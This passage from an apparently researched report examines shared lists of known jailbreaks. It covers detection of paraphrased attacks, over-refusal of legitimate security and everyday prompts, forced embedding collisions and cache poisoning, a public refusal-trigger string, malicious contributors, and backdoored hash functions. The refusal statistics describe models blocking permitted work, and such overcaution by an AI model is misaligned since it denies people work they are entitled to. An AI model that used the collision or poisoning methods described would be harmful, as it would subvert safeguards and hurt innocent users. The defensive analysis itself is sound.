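Jaiswal and colleagues say that storing known attacks as embeddings lets a system detect paraphrased attacks, works across languages, and rarely misses variations of known jailbreaks. Their experiment doesn't test these claims, because they ran 74 difficult prompts on each of six small models without comparing original attacks with their paraphrases or translations. They also don't report the similarity threshold, the share of attacks the search flagged, or how many harmless prompts it blocked.

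However, 25–30% of attacks still succeeded on the larger models. If the system blocked every prompt it flagged, the search must have missed at least that share, and probably more, since the models would have refused some attacks on their own. Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that embeddings alone are not enough, and they warn that attackers can design prompts to differ from the stored ones. The claim about paraphrases is reasonable for light rewording and, given the cross-lingual results, for translated templates, but too strong as a general statement.

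There is less evidence on multi-turn attacks, in which a user spreads the attack over several messages. Piet and colleagues exclude them, and the eight methods Xiang and colleagues used each transform a single prompt. A system that checks each message separately might not flag any of them. If it checked the whole conversation instead, the ordinary text around the attack would lower the conversation's similarity to any entry in the database.

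### Testing what a prompt does

A rewritten jailbreak has to keep its effect, so a company can also look for that effect. Piet and colleagues built a system that checks prompts after a model gives a harmful-looking answer. It separates the template from the request and tries the template with ten other harmful requests. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system treats the template as a jailbreak.

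This caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts. It also caught 51% and 79% of the successful prompts from the two automated attack methods that the classifier had mostly missed. It comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, and it needs many extra model calls. But it would be a good way to find rewritten jailbreaks to add to a list, because it doesn't depend on their wording.

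### Finding paraphrased outputs

The strongest evidence for searching stored text comes from research on a different problem, detecting text written by language models. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) trained a model to paraphrase whole paragraphs and used it on text from three language models. Detectors that look for statistical signs of machine writing did badly on the paraphrased text. DetectGPT, for example, detected 70.3% of the original GPT-2 texts but only 4.6% after heavy paraphrasing, at a threshold that flagged 1% of human-written texts.

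As an alternative, Krishna and colleagues proposed that a provider store everything its model writes and search the store for close matches. In tests on two stores of 15 million passages each, at the same rate of false positives, the search found 97.3% of the paraphrases in the store based on books and 80.4% in the one based on Wikipedia. As the stores grew from 1 million to 15 million passages, detection fell by one percentage point for books and by almost ten for Wikipedia. The search found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases when it had only 20 words to match, and it needed about 50 to work well.

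A plain word search found paraphrased answers more reliably than embeddings did. The researchers used BM25, a standard search-engine method that scores texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. In a store of 9,000 answers from all three models, it found 95.2% of the heavily paraphrased GPT-2 answers, while the embedding search found 75.4%. The paraphrases probably kept many names and technical terms that have no good substitute. Instructions for making a weapon also contain such terms, so a word search might work well on them, but the researchers didn't test dangerous text.

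Repeated paraphrasing is harder to withstand. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which five rounds of paraphrasing cut the accuracy of this kind of search by 75%. The survey adds that it is unclear whether the texts kept their meaning. Krishna and colleagues had expected repeated paraphrasing to change the meaning too much. Whether the meaning survives is important for harmful outputs, because instructions that have lost their details after five rewrites may no longer be dangerous.

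A list of harmful outputs would face another difficulty. The experiments covered only paraphrases of one particular text, but a model that gets the same dangerous question again writes a new answer. In their tests on question answering, Krishna and colleagues set the threshold so that 99% of human-written answers to the same questions did not count as matches. That threshold suits a detector of machine writing, which should tell separate answers to one question apart, but a list of harmful outputs should match any answer with the same dangerous content. A looser threshold would help, but it would also flag textbooks and news reports on the same subject.

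### Why a company can search its own outputs more easily

It is practical for one company to store all its model's answers. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT's answers would take up about five terabytes a month, which fits on a portable hard disk. They noted that OpenAI already kept conversations for at least 30 days. Searching a month's answers would have taken about 130 seconds on an ordinary laptop, and a provider's computers could do it much faster. The company can also limit the search to relevant dates and restrict who uses it and how often.

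A consortium would start with much less, because it would have only the outputs that its members had noticed and chosen to submit, and one provider can't search another's records. If the members pooled everything, they would give competitors their users' private conversations, because answers often repeat details from the questions. Text from open models that people run on their own computers would still be missing, since no provider receives it.

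A store that mixes several models' answers is also somewhat harder to search. When Krishna and colleagues combined three models' answers to the same questions, the embedding search found 75% of the heavily paraphrased GPT-2 answers, compared with 88% when the store held only GPT-2's. The word search fell less, from 98% to 95%.

Companies could avoid most of these problems by sharing only confirmed examples and searching their own records for them. If one company listed a jailbreak in June, together with an answer it produced, another could search its logs from April and May for similar prompts and answers and find accounts that had used the jailbreak before it was listed. Attackers who reworded the prompt once they suspected it was on a list would not change the copies they had already sent. Neither company would have to share any conversations.

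## Can a harmless prompt be made to match a listed attack?

A harmless prompt can match a listed jailbreak by accident, most obviously when somebody quotes the jailbreak. Researchers have also deliberately caused false matches in several systems that compare texts by meaning. They attacked related systems rather than a shared list of jailbreaks, so their success rates are only a rough guide to how well the attacks would work on such a list.

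An accidental match mostly hurts the person who sent the prompt. A refusal wastes a few minutes, but a closed account or a report to the police could do lasting damage. An attacker who engineers a collision can cause the same harm to a chosen victim or to everyone who uses a particular app. They can also delay the review of real attacks by filling the queue with thousands of harmless matches, although pasting public jailbreaks works just as well for this.

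If false alarms become too much of a burden, a company may stop checking the list. Its users then lose the protection, and the other members probably lose a contributor.

### Quoting a jailbreak without using it

Linguists distinguish between using words and mentioning them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) applies this distinction to filters for hate speech and misinformation. Someone who quotes a hateful statement to rebut it only mentions it, but a filter may flag the rebuttal.

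A harmless prompt can easily match a listed attack because a fingerprint depends on the text, not the sender's purpose. Suppose a teacher pastes a listed 400-word template into a chatbot with a 30-word question about why the template used to work. The prompt shares about 93% of its word pairs with the entry. An attacker who adds a 30-word harmful request to the same template gets the same score, so no threshold can separate the two prompts.

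A novelist's prompt can match a listed attack without quoting one, because ordinary role-play prompts resemble many jailbreaks. In a test by Xiang and colleagues, the closest thing to a measurement on a real list, a search of stored attacks blocked 22% of harmless prompts chosen to resemble attacks.

### How often prompt filters flag harmless text

There are more measurements for classifiers. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words common in prompt injections, such as "ignore", and found that some filters had learned to treat such words as proof of an attack. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested newer filters on the same set, which has three groups of about 113 prompts each. The Granite filter flagged 1.8% of prompts with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three. Between the same two groups, Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.5% and Llama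 Guard 4's from 0% to 2.7%. ShieldGemma flagged nothing, though a filter that lets through too many real attacks can also get this result.

Jailbreak detectors also mistake everyday questions for attacks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) gives the example of a shop owner who asks about common shoplifting methods to look out for them. Detectors can also flag a question about Harry Potter's criminal history.

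Security workers are more likely to have harmless prompts refused because they need the same vocabulary as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a competition in which American students defend computer networks. All were legitimate, but the models refused or gave vague answers to 12.2% of them. The rate was 30.5% for prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% for the rest.

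Models refused 21.8% of requests from students who said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of requests from the others. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too. Models refused 50% of prompts that combined a claim of permission with attack vocabulary, but judging by the published percentages, there were only about ten such prompts.

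These models date from 2024 and refused requests without checking a list. Among the ten prompts closest in meaning to a refused one, as measured by embeddings, 32.7% were also refused, compared with 12.3% of those closest to an accepted one. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found a similar pattern inside models, where the harmless queries they refused were closer to wording left over from harmful training examples. If legitimate security work is this close to attacks, a list that matches by embedding will probably flag some of it.

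Companies sometimes accept many false alarms on purpose. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average. They blocked almost all biology questions, and an August update cut those interventions by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

Training a classifier to block even one known jailbreak can make it flag more harmless prompts. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a classifier that the company retrained after Amazon researchers reported a way around its cyber safeguards. The new version stops that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic doesn't say how many more.

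### Forced matches in caches

Most of the evidence on deliberate collisions comes from semantic caches, which save money by reusing old answers. The cache compares the embedding of each new question with those of earlier questions. If the similarity is above a threshold, it returns the stored answer without running the model. A shared list that used embeddings would make the same comparison, but it would block any prompt that matched.

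*Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (2020) showed that unrelated texts could be written so that language models treat them as similar. Its methods required access to the model's internals, but later attackers did not need that access.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, tried to make 50 ordinary questions match malicious entries they had planted in a cache, without knowing the cache's embedding model or threshold. They succeeded about 87% of the time when they tested every attempt on the target, and 83% when they ran most of the search on a public embedding model. On services from Amazon and Microsoft, the rates were between 78% and 88%. They allowed up to 1,000 search steps for each attack.

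Knowing the exact embedding model raised the match rate to between 92% and 94%. Text tuned on one model and tried on another matched between 50% and 87% of the time, with higher rates when the models were similar. A company therefore gets some protection from keeping secret which embedding model it uses, but not much if the model is popular or similar to a popular one.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, reached similar rates against three commercial services, also without knowing the embedding model: 82% on Amazon's, 89% on Microsoft's and 87% on Alibaba's. One use they list is censorship, where someone asking for help planning a trip to the United States could receive a stored refusal.

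Any user can add an entry to one of these shared caches by asking a question, but only contributors can add one to a jailbreak list. An outsider would therefore have to make a harmless prompt match an existing entry. To do that, they would need to know or guess what the entry contains, which is easy for a public jailbreak but much harder for a confidential one. The cache studies didn't test this version of the attack.

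Adjusting the threshold doesn't solve the problem, as Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, explain for caches. The same argument applies to a list. Let $e$ be an entry, $a$ a reworded version of that attack, and $h$ a harmless prompt. If

$$\cos(h,e) \ge \cos(a,e),$$

then any threshold low enough to catch $a$ also flags $h$. A cleverer way of comparing the two embeddings may help, but it can't recover information that the embedding model discarded. For that, the system has to go back to the text.

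### Texts that match almost everything

Some texts, called hubs, turn up in search results far more often than others, whatever people search for. They occur naturally when an embedding model represents texts as long lists of numbers, and attackers can also make them. According to *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026), normal documents appear in the results of 2–5% of searches, and hubs in 20–50% or more. One method the paper describes for making hubs requires access to the embedding model.

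*Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) showed that a few planted passages could be retrieved for many queries, including ones the attacker had never seen. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) reported success rates of up to 94.4% when planted items made up 1% of a database. The attacker inserted embeddings directly and didn't need to know what users would search for.

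These rates would probably be lower on a jailbreak list. A search engine returns the nearest items even if none is very close, whereas a list would match a prompt to a hub only if the two were close enough to pass a fixed threshold. A natural hub could still cause an unusual number of false matches, but the list's operators could look for one by testing every new entry against a large sample of harmless prompts. This check is less reliable against deliberate hubs. The detection method tested in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* worked well against one form of the attack and largely failed against another.

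### Making a safeguard refuse harmless requests

In a third group of attacks, an attacker inserts text into another person's prompts so that a safeguard blocks them. Zhang, Xiong and Mao tested this in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), using harmless questions about programming, mathematics and other subjects. They attacked classifiers and safety-trained models, none of which used a list or needed an embedding model. The attacker needs a way to change the victim's prompts, such as tampering with the template an app puts around each request.

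| Safeguard | What the attacker could see | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Everything | 82–99% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Its answers | 51–87% |
| GPT-3.5 | Its answers | 16–53% |
| GPT-4o | Its answers | 12–16% |
| GPT-4o | Nothing (text tuned on Llama Guard 3) | 0.7% |

The inserted text could be as short as 30 characters and didn't have to look dangerous. It worked best on short prompts and when it always appeared in the same place. Zhang, Xiong and Mao also tried two existing defenses, but these weakened the filters so much that they caught fewer than 30% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless ones.

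An attack on Anthropic's Claude models comes closer to what could happen with exact matching. Anthropic had published a string that made the models refuse, so that developers could test how their software handled refusals. In *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, Frichette explains that anyone could put the string in a document or other material Claude would read. The model would then refuse for as long as the string remained in the conversation. Attackers needed no knowledge of the model beyond its public documentation, and Frichette points to a case involving malware. Anthropic had removed the behaviour by May 2026.

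A shared list could recreate this weakness if companies blocked every copy of a listed prompt, including copies in files and web pages, because every public entry would then work as a test string. Companies can reduce the risk by treating text that a user types differently from text that a model finds while doing a task. For example, if a web page contains a listed jailbreak, the system could remove that passage and let the model read the rest.

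### Adding a second check

Collisions should be harder to create if a prompt must pass two different checks to count as a match. The best evidence comes from *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). When a question matches one in the cache, the system generates the first 20 tokens of a new answer and compares them with the stored answer. Attackers have much less control over how the model answers somebody else's question than over the wording of a prompt, which they can choose freely.

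In the main tests, the second check cut the success rate of collisions from 79–95% to 0–4%. One subtler attack still succeeded 14% of the time, and another, designed around the 20-token limit, succeeded 17% of the time. The rate of genuine matches also fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The second check took 50 to 109 milliseconds each time, but it ran only after the first check had found a match.

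Something similar might work for jailbreaks. A harmless prompt that someone has forced to match a listed attack should still produce a harmless answer, so a company could check the start of the answer before deciding what to do. The model would have to begin answering a possible attack, but the company could withhold the answer from the user until the check is complete. Nobody in these studies tried this with jailbreaks.

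Another option is to require several embedding models all to agree. Embedding models make many of the same mistakes, so this helps less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, if each model let through a proportion $p$ of collisions, $m$ models would together let through only $p^m$. Four models that each missed 10% would miss one collision in 10,000. Liang and colleagues found that going from one model to four reduced the harder attacks by a factor of only two to four, while genuine matches fell from 91% to 86%.

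A fuzzy text hash would probably be more independent of the embedding, because it compares wording instead of meaning. If a system required both to match, a harmless prompt that collided with a listed attack in the embedding but shared few words with it would not be flagged. But the system would also miss a real jailbreak that somebody had thoroughly reworded, which the embedding was meant to catch.

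Some other checks need less computation. Zhang, Yao and colleagues look for extra material in a stored question by removing parts of it and testing whether the match improves. Their method blocked between 82.0% and 98.2% of malicious cache entries while wrongly rejecting 5% of valid matches, and added at most about a tenth of a millisecond. It needs the full text of the stored question, so companies that exchanged only fingerprints couldn't use it.

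Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried adding a secret piece of text to every question before computing its embedding. This lowered the attack's success rate by up to 21 percentage points, but the rate stayed above 60%. They also considered giving each user a separate cache, which stops attacks on other users but gives up most of the savings. Separating a shared list this way would defeat its purpose.

### Reviewing matches before punishing anyone

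GIFCT and Lantern already require human judgement before a company acts on a match. A reviewer can easily see that a teacher was asking about a jailbreak, and can dismiss the match before it affects the teacher's account. But a chatbot has to respond within seconds, so the company has to decide whether to block the prompt before a reviewer sees it, and review can't usually prevent a wrongful refusal.

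The main harm from these false alarms is lost staff time. At five minutes per alarm, 10,000 matching prompts would take 833 hours to review, and an attacker could send that many with a simple program. Grouping alarms by account would help, because a reviewer could dismiss thousands of near-identical prompts at once. However, an attacker could spread the prompts across many accounts.

Review also reduces users' privacy, since somebody has to read their prompts. For Fable 5 and similar models, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives. It says it records every time a person looks at the data and deletes almost all of it after the 30 days.

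### Treating a match as one signal among several

A company could also penalise a user only after two or more matches, which would protect almost everyone from random errors. Suppose a user sends 1,000 prompts a month, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of an accidental match. The chance of at least one match that month is about one in 1,000, but the chance of two or more is about one in 2 million.

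It would do less for people whose matches aren't random. A teacher preparing a lesson on jailbreaks might cause 20 matches in an afternoon, and so might someone using an app that an attacker has tampered with. For them, the company needs other evidence, such as whether the model's answers were harmful or whether the same text appears in every request from the app. Waiting for that evidence also gives real attackers more attempts.

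Anthropic uses classifiers alongside access controls, safety training and later monitoring, but it hasn't published how much each contributes or how it weighs them. It has also made false alarms less disruptive for users. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. The same fallback would be a reasonable response to an uncertain match with a shared list, provided the second model is too weak to give dangerous help if the match is real.

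Researchers who regularly work with listed prompts could apply for an exemption. Anthropic offers some verified biology and security professionals access with fewer safeguards. Exemptions work better than trusting a claim of permission in the prompt, which an attacker can copy. However, somebody has to check each applicant, and anyone who steals an exempt account gets the exemption too.

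## What can a malicious contributor do to a shared list?

A malicious contributor can get innocent material blocked at every company that uses the list. The simplest way is to submit something harmless under a false label. A more careful attacker submits an item that looks like a proper entry but whose fingerprint also matches innocent material. Someone who controls the model that computes the fingerprints can change what every entry matches.

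The person behind a bad entry may not belong to the exchange. A hacker may have broken into a member's account, or a government may have pressured a member. An outsider can also send a crafted item to an honest member, who inspects it, sees nothing wrong and adds it.

### How sharing spreads a bad entry

Members of a shared list rely on one another's judgement, because rechecking every entry would undo much of the benefit of sharing. When one contributor adds a false entry, every company that automatically applies the list repeats the mistake.

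An experiment with antivirus software suggests how quickly false reports can spread. According to Krebs on Security (2015), a German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that the antivirus maker Kaspersky had detected them as malicious. VirusTotal collects data on suspicious files and passes it to security companies. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 companies were calling the files dangerous. These figures come from a January 2010 presentation by an analyst at Kaspersky, which had an interest in the result because it was complaining that competitors copied its findings.

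The copying also made the mistake look well supported, because a customer who saw 14 companies flag a file would reasonably assume that each had examined it.

A contributor to a shared list of jailbreaks could do similar damage to a competitor's AI app by listing the standard instructions that the app puts in front of every request. If only one AI company blocked that text, the app's developer could switch to another company's model, but if all of them used the same list, the app would stop working with all their models at once.

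### The allegations against Kaspersky

In August 2015 Reuters reported that two former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of tricking competitors' software into treating harmless files as malicious. The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast. The former employees said Kaspersky submitted doctored versions of legitimate files, similar enough to the originals that a competitor's software might flag the originals too. They said Microsoft was a target because many smaller security companies followed its lead.

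Kaspersky denied this and said that it had been a victim itself in November 2012, when an unknown party manipulated it into flagging files from the Chinese internet company Tencent, the Russian company Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam. Leading antivirus companies met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to compare what they knew about such incidents. Kaspersky Lab (2015) said in its response to Reuters that it was still unclear who was responsible.

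AVG and Microsoft had also noticed a campaign to cause false alarms but had never named a culprit, according to ITPro's *Kaspersky allegations*. So the companies broadly agree that somebody was planting bad files, and the dispute is over who did it.

Security executives told Reuters that the damage was hard to measure. Antivirus software raises false alarms for many reasons, and companies often catch a bad detection after it has affected only a few customers. Sabotage is also hard to prove, because a planted entry can look the same as an honest mistake. Operators of a jailbreak list would do better to suspend contributors whose entries are often wrong than to wait for proof of malice.

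### The lawsuit over the terrorism list

In February 2022 a group of adult performers sued Meta and the companies behind OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content. They alleged that Meta had colluded with OnlyFans to hide posts by performers who used competing sites. According to *Class Action Alleges Meta, OnlyFans ‘Blacklisted’ Certain Adult Performers*, they alleged that Meta did this by treating them as terrorists or other "dangerous individuals" and adding their content to a shared industry database of fingerprints. According to a court filing by Meta (2024), the performers claimed that OnlyFans had bribed Meta employees to do this. In the same filing, Meta identified the database as the one it uses to share terrorist content through GIFCT.

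Meta denied all of this, saying that there had been no bribes and that there was no evidence that its terrorism tools had been misused. It said it had removed or hidden some of the performers' posts under its ordinary rules against directing users to pornographic websites.

Judge William Alsup dismissed OnlyFans' British owner from the case in August 2023 because the California court lacked jurisdiction over it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OnlyFans Wins Dismissal in Instagram Traffic Conspiracy Case* (2023). In September 2024 he ruled for Meta without a trial, finding that the performers had had ample opportunity to support their claims but had "failed to find any proof". But he criticised Meta's "questionable recordkeeping" for its internal list of dangerous organisations and individuals.

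The case is therefore not evidence that anyone poisoned the terrorism list, but it shows how hard such a claim is to investigate. The performers had no way to look themselves up in the database, and the matter took two and a half years to resolve. If the operators of a list record who added each entry, when and on what evidence, a victim can request those records in court, and a falsely accused company can clear itself much sooner.

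### Entries that pass inspection and match something else

Anyone who looks at the item will notice a false label. In *Experimental Analyses of the Physical Surveillance Risks in Client-Side Content Scanning*, Hooda, Labunets and colleagues (2024) studied entries that would pass that check. In client-side scanning, a phone or computer compares the user's pictures with a list before encrypting them, and reports any that match.

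The attacker in the study is a government that wants to watch a particular place, such as a room where a journalist meets sources. The government submits pictures that look illegal to the people who run the list but have fingerprints close to those of photographs taken in the room. Once they are on the list, when a visitor takes a photograph in the room, the phone reports a match and the government sees the photograph.

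This attacker needs a lot of access. Hooda and colleagues assume it has about 500 photographs of the place, which could come from an online hotel tour, and a supply of illegal-looking pictures. It must also be able to read the pictures that phones report, either through a law that requires companies to hand them over or through an agent inside the company. But it doesn't have to be a contributor, since it can send the crafted pictures to an honest organisation that adds them to the list.

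The experiments tested the attack on photographs of six places, four tourist sights and two ordinary rooms, with harmless pictures standing in for illegal ones. Adding about 1,000 planted entries to a list of 500,000 was enough to flag over 30% of the photographs from some places. The experiments covered PDQ and SSCD-Hash, a fingerprint based on a neural network.

| Fingerprint | Photographs caught, average of six places | Photographs caught, best result | Harmless pictures of other scenes flagged, before and after |
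|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 23.7% | 31% | 0.218%, then 0.267% |
| SSCD-Hash | 36.2% | 61% | 0.412%, then 0.474% |

Planting 500 entries caught 15% of photographs, and planting 5,000 caught 53%. The attack caught 57% of photographs when little in the room had changed, 36% when the lighting was new and 32% when someone had moved the furniture.

Hooda and colleagues argue that the attack could go unnoticed because it adds so few false matches, but this depends on the system already having many. At PDQ's rate of 0.218%, a service that handles 4.5 billion pictures a day would wrongly flag almost 10 million of them before any attack. Apple (2021) reported a far lower rate for NeuralHash, with three false matches among 100 million photographs compared with NCMEC's list. On a system like that, the extra 490 false matches per million that the attack added in the PDQ test would be obvious. A company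 can get closer to Apple's rate by setting a stricter threshold, which would also weaken the attack but miss more altered copies.

The attack also takes a lot of work, because each planted entry has to start from a different illegal-looking picture and get past a reviewer. But a thousand entries would be easy to overlook on a list as long as GIFCT's.

For text, the closest evidence comes from the attacks on semantic caches, which also relied on planted entries. A malicious contributor to a shared jailbreak list could plant entries too.

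### Corrupting the fingerprint function

An attacker who supplies the fingerprint function doesn't need to plant a thousand entries. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) trained a function that recognises copies of listed pictures but also secretly recognises one person's face.

Jain and colleagues assume that the attacker provides the function and sets the matching threshold, perhaps because a government requires platforms to use its software. The attacker can add a few entries to the list, can see the pictures that match, and has photographs of the target. Jain and colleagues used 100 photographs, and the attack worked nearly as well with 50.

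They trained ten of these functions, each for a different person, and compared them with ten ordinary ones. The figures are medians.

| Measure | Ordinary function | Function with a hidden purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of listed pictures found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| New photographs of the target found | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| New photographs of other people found | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Other people mistaken for the target, per million | 5.7 | 82.7 |

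A single planted entry was enough to activate the function's hidden purpose. Jain and colleagues altered a harmless picture, which stood in for an illegal one, so that it had the right fingerprint but looked almost the same as before. With that one entry, the function found as many photographs of the target as with 100. They also trained one function to find ten people, and it found 51% of the photographs of those people.

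An auditor would probably miss this. The function finds listed pictures as well as an ordinary one does, doesn't recognise faces in general, and flags about as many harmless pictures overall. An auditor who tested it with photographs of the target would see the difference at once, so Jain and colleagues don't call it undetectable. But the auditor would first have to suspect that the function could recognise a particular person, and then guess who it was.

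The attack is better at following a known suspect than at finding a person in a large population. At 83 false matches per million, a billion photographs of other people would produce about 83,000 false matches for someone to sort through.

An ordinary contributor can't do any of this by adding entries, as long as the function isn't trained on the list. Hooda and colleagues point out that neither PDQ nor SSCD-Hash is. If the operators of a jailbreak list trained their embedding model on the entries, every contributor would gain some influence over what the model treats as similar. Classifiers trained on the entries would have the same problem.

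Hooda and colleagues consider a corrupted function riskier for the attacker than planted entries. Researchers can take apart a function that runs on people's phones, and a routine update may remove its hidden purpose, whereas a confidential list gets little scrutiny and its entries tend to stay. This argument is weaker for a jailbreak list, because outsiders couldn't inspect an embedding model on a company's servers either. Companies would be better protected if they shared full prompts and each computed fingerprints with a model it had chosen itself. A corrupted model would then affect only the company that used it. Crafted entries would also work less reliably, since text tuned on one embedding model often fails to match on another.

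### Vetting members and checking their evidence

Admission rules like Lantern's keep out casual troublemakers and give members something to lose if they cheat, but they do little against a crafted item that an outsider sends to an honest member. Jailbreak exchanges are particularly vulnerable to this because much of their material comes from freelance researchers and bug-bounty hunters.

A shared list could also require contributors to supply evidence with each entry, such as the full prompt, the model's answers and the date of the test. Another member could then recompute the fingerprint to confirm that it matches the prompt, and run the prompt to see whether it works. This would expose a harmless text falsely labelled as a jailbreak.

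A prompt can be a working jailbreak and still match harmless text, so members also need to test what else an entry matches. They can do this by comparing it with a sample of ordinary prompts before it takes effect. If an entry matches a proportion $p$ of harmless prompts, the chance of finding at least one false match in a sample of $N$ is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If an entry matches one harmless prompt in 100,000, testing it on 300,000 harmless prompts gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false match, and a company could run that test in minutes.

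A targeted entry that matches only one small app's prompts might still get through, because a general sample may not include any of them. Each company should therefore test new entries on its own recent traffic, where the app's prompts are more likely to appear, and check whether the false matches come from a single customer.

### Requiring two contributors

Apple planned a stronger rule in 2021 for its scan of iCloud photos. It would have used only fingerprints that at least two child-safety organisations, under different governments, had supplied independently. Its engineers assumed that an innocent picture might get onto one organisation's list, either by mistake or because somebody had forced the organisation to add it.

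Suppose ten companies contribute to a shared list of known jailbreaks, and an entry takes effect only after two of them have submitted it. One dishonest member submits the standard text of a competitor's app. The other nine have no reason to submit the same text, so the entry never takes effect. If two members collude, the entry takes effect immediately, and the remaining eight may trust it more because two members submitted it.

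Suppose that in any year an attacker has a probability $p$ of gaining control of each of the $n$ members, independently of the others. The chance that the attacker controls at least two is

$$1-(1-p)^n-np(1-p)^{n-1}.$$

With $p$ at 2%, the results are:

| Members | Attacker controls at least one | Attacker controls at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1.6% |
| 40 | 55% | 19% |

For a list with ten members, the rule cuts the risk by a factor of 11. But a 40-member list with the rule is about as exposed as a ten-member list without it. An exchange of that size could require three backers, which would reduce the risk to about 5%.

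The calculation is optimistic because members aren't independent. One government may be able to pressure every company in its country, which is why Apple wanted organisations from different jurisdictions. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum are all American, so under Apple's version of the rule they couldn't list any jailbreaks without a partner abroad.

The rule also delays good entries. Suppose one company finds a new jailbreak, and each of the other nine has a 0.2% chance per day of discovering it too. The chance that at least one of them does so on a given day is

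$$1-0.998^9 \approx 1.8\%,$$

so the second submission arrives after 56 days on average. The smaller groups of prompts in JailbreakHub lasted only 42 days on average, so by then many attackers would have moved on. If a jailbreak stayed secret, it might never get a second submission, even though other companies would benefit from knowing about it.

Waiting is less of a problem for abuse images, because the same pictures circulate for decades.

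A quicker version would let the second company confirm an entry instead of discovering it. The first company would send the prompt, and the second would test and approve it, perhaps within a day. This would still be a good defense against false labels but a weak one against crafted entries, because both companies are looking at the same text and may both find it convincing. Hooda and colleagues note that an attacker could similarly get round Apple's rule by submitting the same altered picture to both organisations.

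Confirming entries also takes work that members may not do. GIFCT's members have commented on so few entries that most of the list would have been inactive if each entry had needed a second member's approval. Members could approve entries automatically, but then the second approval would mean as little as the 14 antivirus verdicts.

A list could avoid much of the delay by letting companies make limited use of new entries right away. They could record matches or send them to a slower check, and block prompts automatically only after a second company had confirmed the entry.

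Apple's minimum of about 30 matching pictures per account would have been a further obstacle. If Hooda's average catch rates applied to NeuralHash, a visitor would have to store roughly 80 to 130 photographs of the place before Apple could see any of them, which would defeat most attempts to watch a hotel room. The minimum would protect less against the hidden face recognition, because someone's own phone may easily hold the 45 or so pictures of them that the attack would need.

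Apple dropped the plan despite these protections. In a letter to a child-safety campaign, Apple (2023) wrote that it couldn't build the system without "ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users". It also asked how users could be sure that nobody had turned such a tool towards political activity or religious persecution. Apple had intended the two-jurisdiction rule to address that concern.

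### Proving who approved a list

Users normally have to trust a list's operators about what is on it. Apple would have published a short code computed from each version of its encrypted list, so people could check that their phone had the same version as everyone else's. An outside auditor could also have confirmed that the list contained only fingerprints that both organisations had supplied.

*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents three cryptographic methods that would let the public check a list without seeing it. One proves that named outside groups have approved the list. Another proves that a particular piece of lawful content isn't on it. The third ensures that users eventually learn if the system has wrongly matched something of theirs. Scheffler and colleagues describe the methods as efficient enough for practical use but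 accept that technology alone can't settle whether a list deserves trust.

A proof of approval stops the operators from secretly adding entries after the outside groups have signed, and makes it harder for a government to add fingerprints without those groups' knowledge. It doesn't protect against a crafted entry that the groups approved because it looked genuine, since the proof would still be valid.

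Proving that an item is absent from the list would help people who already suspect a problem, but not someone who visits a bugged hotel room and has no reason to ask. If the operators of the terrorism list had adopted a method like this, it could have given the adult performers an answer about specific posts without a lawsuit. The proof would have to rule out every entry close enough to match, because one that covered only the exact fingerprint could miss a crafted entry close to it.

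Telling users about false matches is probably the most useful of the three against crafted entries, because it doesn't require anyone to know what to look for. If 50 people who had photographed the same hotel room all received notices, they or the operators might work out what had happened. But notification comes too late to prevent the first intrusion, and somebody has to recognise that the matches were false.

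### Appeals, expiry and removal

For jailbreaks, the company can tell a user straight away that it blocked a prompt because of a shared entry, and offer an appeal. The developer of a blocked app would be especially likely to appeal, since every customer would be complaining. The appeal should go to someone other than the contributor, who may have added the entry by mistake or planted it.

Removing an entry shouldn't depend on its contributor either. Lantern leaves deletion to the uploader, which works for honest mistakes, but a malicious contributor has no reason to cooperate. The operators need to be able to suspend an entry themselves, along with everything else from the same contributor or outside source while they investigate, which requires a record of where each entry came from.

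They could also suspend an entry automatically when reviewers dismiss too many of its matches, which would soon catch a crafted entry. But an attacker could abuse this rule by sending harmless prompts that quote a real jailbreak, waiting for reviewers to dismiss the matches, and using the jailbreak once its entry was suspended. A safer system would stop blocking prompts that match a doubtful entry but keep recording the matches until someone has examined the entry.

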